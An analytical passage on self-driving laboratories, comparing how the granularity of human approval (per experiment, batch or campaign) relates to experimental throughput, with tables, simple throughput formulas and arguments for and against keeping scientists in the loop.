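Random order is a weak opponent because it ignores the layout of the plate. A chemist might instead measure all six oxidants at one strength, then measure the winner at the other three strengths. Permanganate was far ahead at every strength, so this rule always finds the best well within nine injections. If the chemist happens to start with the highest strength, the best well comes up at injection 3.5 on average. Otherwise it comes up at injection 7, 8 or 9. If all four starting strengths are equally likely, the average is:

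¼ × 3.5 + ¾ × 8 ≈ 6.9

That is about as good as the agent's result, and it needs no language model. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, which also had to rank the six systems and measure a control, and it ignores the failed wells. But it suggests that the plate was too easy to show whether the agent makes good choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed schedules and Bayesian optimisation could also exploit the layout, and leave those comparisons for later work.

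A separate experiment, in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), did compare the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with Bayesian optimisation. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match a target colour. Each campaign made 48 mixtures one at a time in about four hours, without manual intervention. The language model matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third.

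Part of the gap arises because the Bayesian method began with 12 random mixtures, while the language model finished two of the targets in fewer than 12. Each method also attempted each target only once. The result is still encouraging for the agent, because Qin and colleagues hid from the model that the numbers described colours, so it had to rely on the measurements.

The Toronto agent knew the name of every oxidant, so it could have tried permanganate, a familiar strong one, early because of its training, with little help from the results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu found that open-source models tested on genetic and molecular data made little use of results. The models did just as well when the experimental results were shuffled, and classical methods beat them. The colour experiment suggests that Opus 5 uses feedback better than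 those models, but the Toronto team could test this directly by shuffling the archived files among the wells and rerunning the replay.

Human choices can also beat a language model's on a harder problem. In the Liverpool study, a team of chemists and the model each continued from the same earlier results with the same number of batches. When Yeow and colleagues remade the best recipes 15 times each, the chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, while those from two runs of the model averaged 117 and 103. The chemists chose the experiments themselves, which is a larger role than approving someone else's choice.

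Neither the Toronto campaign nor the replay tested having a person approve each measurement. The simulator would make such a test easy to run. A chemist could accept or reject each well that the agent proposed, and the team could record how long the decisions took and whether they led to the best well sooner.

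## Approval granularity and reported speed across the campaigns

The Toronto campaign and the earlier ones, listed in the table below, differ in what people approved, how much work each approval covered, and what speed the researchers reported.

| Campaign | What people approved | Approval unit | Physical assistance and manual steps | Reported speed and baseline | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
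| Adam (2009) | The corrected yeast model | Whole campaign (inferred) | Supplies, waste | Over 1,000 experiments started a day, as capacity; no baseline | Approval of plates; days of running |
| Eve (2015) | Unknown | Not reported | Yeast, supplies, starting some programs | No time; modelled cost saving against screening the whole library | Approval of rounds; length of rounds |
| Ada, first campaigns (2019) | Two variables and their limits | Whole campaign (inferred) | Solutions, slides, a refill every 7 samples | 35 samples in at most 30 hours; "months" by usual methods, not measured | Approval of samples; reasons for idle time |
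| Ada, palladium (2022) | Four variables and eight opening recipes | Whole campaign (inferred) | Solutions, slides, a refill every 40 to 60 experiments | About 2 experiments an hour; in simulation, under 100 samples to beat 10,000 random ones | Approval of samples |
| Mobile robotic chemist (2020) | Ten variables; restarts after failures | Whole campaign, plus single failures (inferred) | Vials, liquids, powders | 688 experiments in 8 days; an estimated 500 to 1,000 times less researcher time than by hand | Number and length of stops |
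| A-Lab (2023) | 57 target compounds | Whole campaign (inferred) | Powders, sample holders, equipment faults | 353 experiments in 17 days; no baseline | Approval of recipes; time lost to faults |
| MIT flow platform (2019) | Each recipe file | Single recipe file (stated) | Testing concentrations, loading solutions | Runs of 2 to 68 hours; no baseline | Time chemists spent completing recipes |
| Coscientist (2023) | Unknown | Not reported | Moving plates, analysing products | Plan ready in under 4 minutes; no baseline | Approval of the robot's code |
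| ChemCrow (2024) | Launch of each synthesis | Single synthesis (stated) | Not reported | None | How long the robot waited for permission |
| Robin (2025) | Which of the ranked drugs to test | Batch (stated) | All laboratory work | Two and a half months from idea to paper; no baseline | Dates of rounds; waiting time |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | Start of each round | Round of 32 to 146 plates (inferred) | Loading, stock solutions, tests by hand | 480 plates in six months; no baseline | Rejections by people; waiting time |
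| Toronto agent (2026) | Goal, wells, method and number of injections | Whole campaign (stated) | Making and filtering the samples | In replay, best well at about the 7th injection, against 14.5 in random order | Time the researcher spent watching |

### Whether coarser approval went with higher speed

Most of these speeds can't be compared, because the teams counted different things. The number of experiments per day comes closest to a common measure, if an experiment means anything a team tested separately, such as a mixture, a film or a growth curve. The rates below are the published counts divided by the published durations.

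| Campaign | Approval unit | Experiments a day, achieved | Experiments a day, claimed or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Round | About 150 to 160 (28,008 to 29,527 mixtures in six months) | Not reported |
| Mobile robotic chemist | Whole campaign | 86 | About 100 |
| Toronto agent | Whole campaign | About 45, in its longest unattended stretch | 96 |
| Ada, first campaigns | Whole campaign | At least 28 | 72 |
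| Adam | Whole campaign | At least 27 | Over 1,000 |
| A-Lab | Whole campaign | 21 | 100 to 200 |
| Robin | Batch | Less than one | Not reported |

The two campaigns in which people approved batches had the highest and lowest reported speeds. The five with a single approval fall in between, and their speeds differ by a factor of four, leaving aside Adam, whose true rate nobody has published. These seven campaigns show no sign that coarser approval goes with higher speed, but they differ in so many other ways that they are poor evidence against it.

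Differences between the tasks explain a lot of the variation in reported speed. Robin's scientists worked by hand on human cells that took a week to mature, and the A-Lab's powders spent hours in a furnace. Parallel equipment explains much of the rest. At Ginkgo, each plate held up to 78 different mixtures, and about 60 on average, during a single 20-hour incubation. Incubating 78 mixtures one after another would take 65 days.

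Robot and instrument speed explains only part of the difference in daily rates between Liverpool and Ada. The slowest step took about 15 minutes per sample in Liverpool and Toronto and 20 minutes at Ada, but Liverpool's daily rate was about three times the minimum for Ada. The main reason may be that Ada stood idle for much of its 30 hours.

The ranking also depends on how speed is measured. Adam ranks first by capacity but fifth by the rate its group demonstrably achieved. Volk and Abolhasani ask teams to publish both figures and give their own microfluidic system as an example. It could take over 1,200 measurements an hour, but took about 100 an hour at the longer reaction times they studied.

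Ada appears twice in the first table, but people approved both sets of campaigns in the same way, so comparing them can't show how approvals affected speed.

Which campaigns get published and remembered could distort the comparison in either direction. A team is unlikely to write up a campaign in which software spent an unattended week on useless experiments, so single approvals may look safer than they are. Fame may have the opposite effect. If campaigns become well known either for being fast or for needing little help, the slow ones people remember will tend to be highly automated, and automation will seem to go with slowness even if the two are unrelated.

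### Speed measured in experiments

Many researchers avoid comparing hours and count experiments instead. Adesiji and colleagues define the acceleration factor as:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments active learning needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result. If random choice takes 120 experiments and active learning takes 20, the factor is 6. Adesiji and colleagues found factors from 1.3 to 100 in published studies, with a median of 6. The enhancement factor compares the best results after an equal number of experiments.

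The acceleration factor depends heavily on the target. In one search for tough structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result from a regular grid of tests, and 56 when the target was the best result the software had found. It also depends on the reference used for comparison. The value of 100 comes from the simulated version of Ada's palladium search. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only 40% directly attempted to benchmark acceleration.

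Few studies use human experts as the baseline. In one that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser searched the same set of reaction data for the highest yield. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists did. The chemists chose experiments, which is harder than approving them, but the result suggests their knowledge helps most at the start.

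Adesiji and colleagues also found that the advantage over random choice usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. For the Liverpool robot's ten variables, that would be 100 to 200 experiments, which is consistent with the point, two days in, when its team could usefully have revised the search. A single sign-off then would have delayed the campaign once.

The acceleration factor does not include waiting time, since an experiment counts the same whether the robot starts it immediately or after a weekend. Another of Volk and Abolhasani's measures, unassisted running time, is more relevant here. It is the longest a laboratory can run before someone has to help. They recommend reporting demonstrated time separately from the time a team believes is possible.

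Approvals also limit how long a robot can run unassisted, because it can't run longer than its approved work lasts. If the Liverpool team had required a sign-off for each batch, its robot could have run for less than four hours at a time without a person. The closest published figure for running time without an approval is the gap of 8 hours and 27 minutes in the Toronto log.

The preprint *Return on Experiment* proposes measuring the information gained per unit of resources used, including what failed experiments teach. Its proposed reporting standard would require teams to define which resources they count. If a team leaves out reviewers' hours, the measure won't reflect the time spent on approvals.

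### What autonomy scales measure

Autonomy scales are an unreliable shortcut for comparing campaigns because they can rate the same machine differently. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* puts the A-Lab at Level 5, the highest of six levels. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) puts it at level IV of five, together with Adam and Ada, because people intervened only minimally. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places the Liverpool robot at the fourth of five levels.

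Volk and Abolhasani use four categories of autonomy, the highest of which is for systems that set their own scientific goals. They wrote in 2024 that no platform had reached it. The A-Lab does not qualify because people picked its targets. It might not even count as fully closed-loop, the next category down, because people cleaned its sample holders and dealt with its faults.

The same level number can also describe different human roles on two scales. In *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, a person at Level 4 keeps a veto over major changes of strategy. Wu and colleagues define level IV by how little people intervene and don't mention a veto. Someone with a veto or a stop button does not always have to approve a decision before it takes effect. A team could therefore publish its level on both scales without making clear whether anyone had to approve its decisions.

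### What a wait for approval costs

A simple model shows when approvals matter. If a laboratory runs one batch at a time and asks for permission before each one:

throughput = batch size ÷ (run time + approval wait)

The approval wait lasts from the software's request to the person's answer. It includes lunch, meetings and nights, so it can be far longer than the review itself. The table applies the formula to three campaigns, assuming that Ginkgo's laboratory runs one plate at a time. None of these teams measured approval waits.

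| Work that one approval covers | Run time | No wait | 10-minute wait | 1-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One film (Ada) | 20 minutes | 72 a day | 48 a day | 18 a day |
| 16 vials (Liverpool) | 232 minutes | 99 a day | 95 a day | 79 a day |
| One full plate of 78 mixtures (Ginkgo) | 20 hours | 94 a day | 93 a day | 89 a day |

A ten-minute approval delay reduces Ada's output by a third and Ginkgo's by about 1%. Approval granularity therefore matters most when experiments are short and the robot runs them one at a time.

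A reviewer's working hours can affect speed more than the length of each review. If a reviewer worked from nine to five and took ten minutes to approve each of Ada's films, Ada would make 16 films a day and finish its 35 samples on the third morning, about 50 hours after starting. The real campaign took at most 30 hours. In Liverpool, the second batch of the day would finish at 5:04 pm, just after the reviewer had left, so the robot would complete two batches a day, or three if the reviewer stayed 15 minutes late.

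A queue of approved work removes much of this cost. If the software asks for the next approval as soon as the current work starts, the robot stands idle only when the answer takes longer than the work:

throughput = approved experiments ÷ the longer of (time to run them, approval wait)

Four Liverpool batches take about 15 and a half hours, so a reviewer who approved four at the end of the afternoon would lose almost no running time overnight. But the software would have to choose all four without results from any of them, so the later choices would be less informed. This drawback doesn't apply to the opening experiments, which the software chooses before there are any results to use.

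The acceleration factor helps to show how much waiting a campaign can afford. Imagine two identical robots, one choosing experiments at random without approvals and the other using active learning with an approval before each step. Active learning still finishes first as long as the wait is shorter than:

(acceleration factor − 1) × run time

At the median factor of 6, Ada could wait up to 100 minutes for each film, and the Liverpool robot more than 19 hours for each batch. These figures assume that the reviewer approves everything. The factor would fall if the reviewer rejected good experiments and rise if they rejected bad ones.

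A laboratory can also require approval only when something looks wrong. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, recommend compulsory human checkpoints whenever measurements fall outside the expected range. If one film in 20 triggered a checkpoint and a scientist took an hour to respond, the average wait would be three minutes per film, and Ada could still make about 63 films a day. Such a checkpoint would also have caught the false score of 2,600 in Ada's first run before the software could learn from it.

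### Approving the Berkeley recipes and the Toronto wells

If a chemist had spent ten minutes approving each of the A-Lab's 353 recipes, approval would have taken about 59 hours, or three and a half hours a day for 17 days. If the chemist had instead spent ten minutes approving each furnace load of eight recipes, the 45 loads would have taken seven and a half hours, or less than half an hour a day. Any part-empty loads would have increased that time.

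Part of the time saved comes from reading less carefully. A chemist who spends ten minutes on a load has 75 seconds for each recipe, and giving every recipe the full ten minutes would take 59 hours however the approvals were grouped. Grouping itself saves time because some recipes, such as the five for a single target, have a lot in common, so the chemist doesn't have to start afresh with each one.

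Approving the opening recipes before the campaign would have taken about 48 of the 59 hours. Approving the 68 or more follow-up recipes would have taken the other 11 hours, or about 40 minutes a day during the campaign. The schedule probably had room for some waiting, because heating occupied each furnace for only about a fifth of the 17 days, not counting cooling. The 59 hours would still have been better spent checking the target list and the X-ray patterns, where the mistakes were.

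In Toronto, requiring a click for each new measurement would have left the instrument idle for most of the researcher's absence. During the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, so at least three of the results must have come from injections it had submitted earlier. At the team's assumed 15 minutes per injection, those three would have kept the instrument busy for about 45 minutes, leaving it idle for more than seven and a half hours.

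The 13 wells would still have been waiting when the researcher returned. They would have taken about another three and a half hours if the researcher had answered each request within a minute, and nearly five and a half if each answer had taken ten minutes. The clicks themselves would have taken a few minutes in total.

A single approval for a list of wells would have avoided the same delay, because the researcher had already asked for every well and the list was known in advance except for repeats. Campaign-wide approval would have had an advantage over a list if the agent had been free to skip wells based on the results.

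### Stoppages and remote repair

Faults can also leave a robot waiting for a person. The Liverpool team reported about one error per 200 samples (0.5%), while the A-Lab's failure rate was about 3.9%. The two teams may have counted different kinds of events, and neither published how long a typical stop lasted.

The length of a stop probably matters more than the number of stops. If the Liverpool robot had three or four errors during its eight-day campaign and each had waited 16 hours for someone to come in, the team would have lost between two and nearly three days. Instead, the operator could check the cameras from home and restart the system, which may help explain how the robot worked 172 of the 192 hours. In the A-Lab, a fault paused one task while other stations kept running, which also limited the delay.

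A restart from home doesn't help if a vial is lying on the floor. Wu and colleagues tested whether an operator could repair such faults remotely by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching a camera on the arm's wrist. They staged three faults:

- a transfer that had stopped halfway, so the operator had to finish moving a vial;
- a missing vial holder, which the operator had to find and put back;
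- a dropped vial, which the operator had to pick up with the arm tilted.

The operators tried controlling the arm with all six directions of movement on a single knob, and with two of the rotations moved to separate keys. The separate keys were associated with faster repairs and less turning of the arm. The study had few participants, and Wu and colleagues treat its statistics as exploratory.

They also demonstrated the method qualitatively in a working self-driving laboratory, but did not measure how much running time remote repair would save. The saving would depend on how often faults occur and how quickly an operator can respond. As with the Liverpool restarts, a remote repair includes an approval if the operator must also decide whether work may resume.

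Less is known about software that writes its own laboratory protocols. Helleckes and colleagues note that it is still unclear how often this software fails in routine use and how much human oversight it needs.

### Seven approval schedules in computational research

None of the laboratory teams in the first table ran the same campaign with different approval units. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Toronto team, ran the closest test, which involved no laboratory. Their paper, *AutoResearchClaw*, describes software they built to take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. They gave it ten topics and varied the stages at which it received human input.

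| Mode | Stages with human input | Topics with a valid result | Mean quality of valid papers, out of 10 | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

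CoPilot, which took human input at six stages considered important, did best, and Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that targeted input beats both full automation and approval of every step. Their acceptance rates, 87.5% for CoPilot and 50% for Step-by-Step, make CoPilot look stronger because they leave out topics without a valid result. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

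The comparison with Step-by-Step is also odd, because both modes received the same guidance at the six important stages and most of Step-by-Step's other interventions were plain approvals. Chance may explain the difference better than the team's suggestion that these interventions added noise, since the software's results vary a lot from run to run. In a separate test on the same ten topics, Full-Auto averaged 5.62 when the team kept the best of three attempts, compared with 4.03 here.

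Scripts supplied the interventions in place of live researchers, so nobody had to wait for an answer. The team reports no times for the seven modes, and the intervention counts in its text differ from those in its table (19 against 6 for CoPilot, and 29 against 23 for Step-by-Step). The experiment therefore provides no evidence about speed. At most, it supports the idea that the content and placement of human input matter more than the number of approvals.

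Well-placed input helped on one topic, where the software had to compare ways of testing statistical models on small samples. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods gave identical results of zero. The program that checks for invented numbers passed the paper because the software had actually measured those zeros. In CoPilot mode, the software received scripted guidance to check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a usable comparison. The A-Lab had a similar problem because its equipment could work properly while the conclusion was wrong.

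*AutoResearchClaw* also has a mode that pauses when the software is uncertain. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has tended to overrule it, and less often where the researcher has usually agreed. This could save a lot of waiting, but if a reviewer approved things out of habit, the system would gradually stop pausing for review.

### The case for people in the loop and the case for removing them

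People who want scientists in the loop mostly argue that human judgement is needed. Scheurer and Reuter argue, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's summary, that current systems can't question the framework they work in. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues write in *The future of self-driving laboratories* (2024) that greatly increasing the number of experiments or calculations has not been enough to speed up the discovery of useful materials. They want scientists to form the hypotheses and help design the reward that the software optimizes, while the software supplies speed and precision.

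Hysmith and colleagues also accept that manual work is slow, that its results vary from person to person, and that people tire and can't run many experiments at once. These are problems with manual labour, and approvals involve very little of it, so one could accept all these points and still want a chemist to approve every batch.

Slow experiments strengthen the case for frequent approvals. Reuter (2024), in *When AIs take over planning*, reports that a self-driving laboratory took a few weeks and fewer than 100 experiments to find a new catalyst composition with an effect comparable to that of compositions from decades of ordinary research. Those decades can't be used to calculate a speedup, because nobody spent them running this search by hand. If each approval took ten minutes, a chemist could have approved every experiment in under 17 hours, or less than an hour a day over three weeks.

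A laboratory that could make a virus more dangerous or produce a controlled drug while unattended has reason, for safety, to require approval of individual experiments, however long the robot has to wait. Helleckes and colleagues give both examples but consider such cases unlikely. They expect most laboratories to become hybrids, with a highly automated core and less frequent steps that people do by hand.

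One argument for removing people starts with the number of decisions. Volk and Abolhasani write that having a person carry data between the equipment and the algorithm is usually impractical for searches that need very many measurements. Liu and colleagues in Toronto argue that many decisions between experiments need expertise but come up constantly. They would give these to an agent and call on the researcher for exceptional ones. The researcher in their paper changed their mind after 20 minutes, which suggests that people will also want to reopen the routine decisions.

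Some experiments leave no time for a person to intervene. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* gives the example of a crack that grows by one micrometre a second and that an instrument has to follow in 0.1-micrometre steps. The crack crosses each step in a tenth of a second, so with a tenfold safety margin, the system has to measure, interpret and act within a hundredth of a second.

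James Le Houx designed the scale for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists typically get 48 to 96 hours. A 16-hour overnight wait would use a sixth to a third of that time. Even so, he considers full autonomy too risky there, because a mistake could damage expensive equipment or a unique sample. He would let software choose individual measurements within set limits and return control to a person if the readings became too uncertain or arrived too late. For systems that plan a whole series of samples, he would keep a human veto over major changes.
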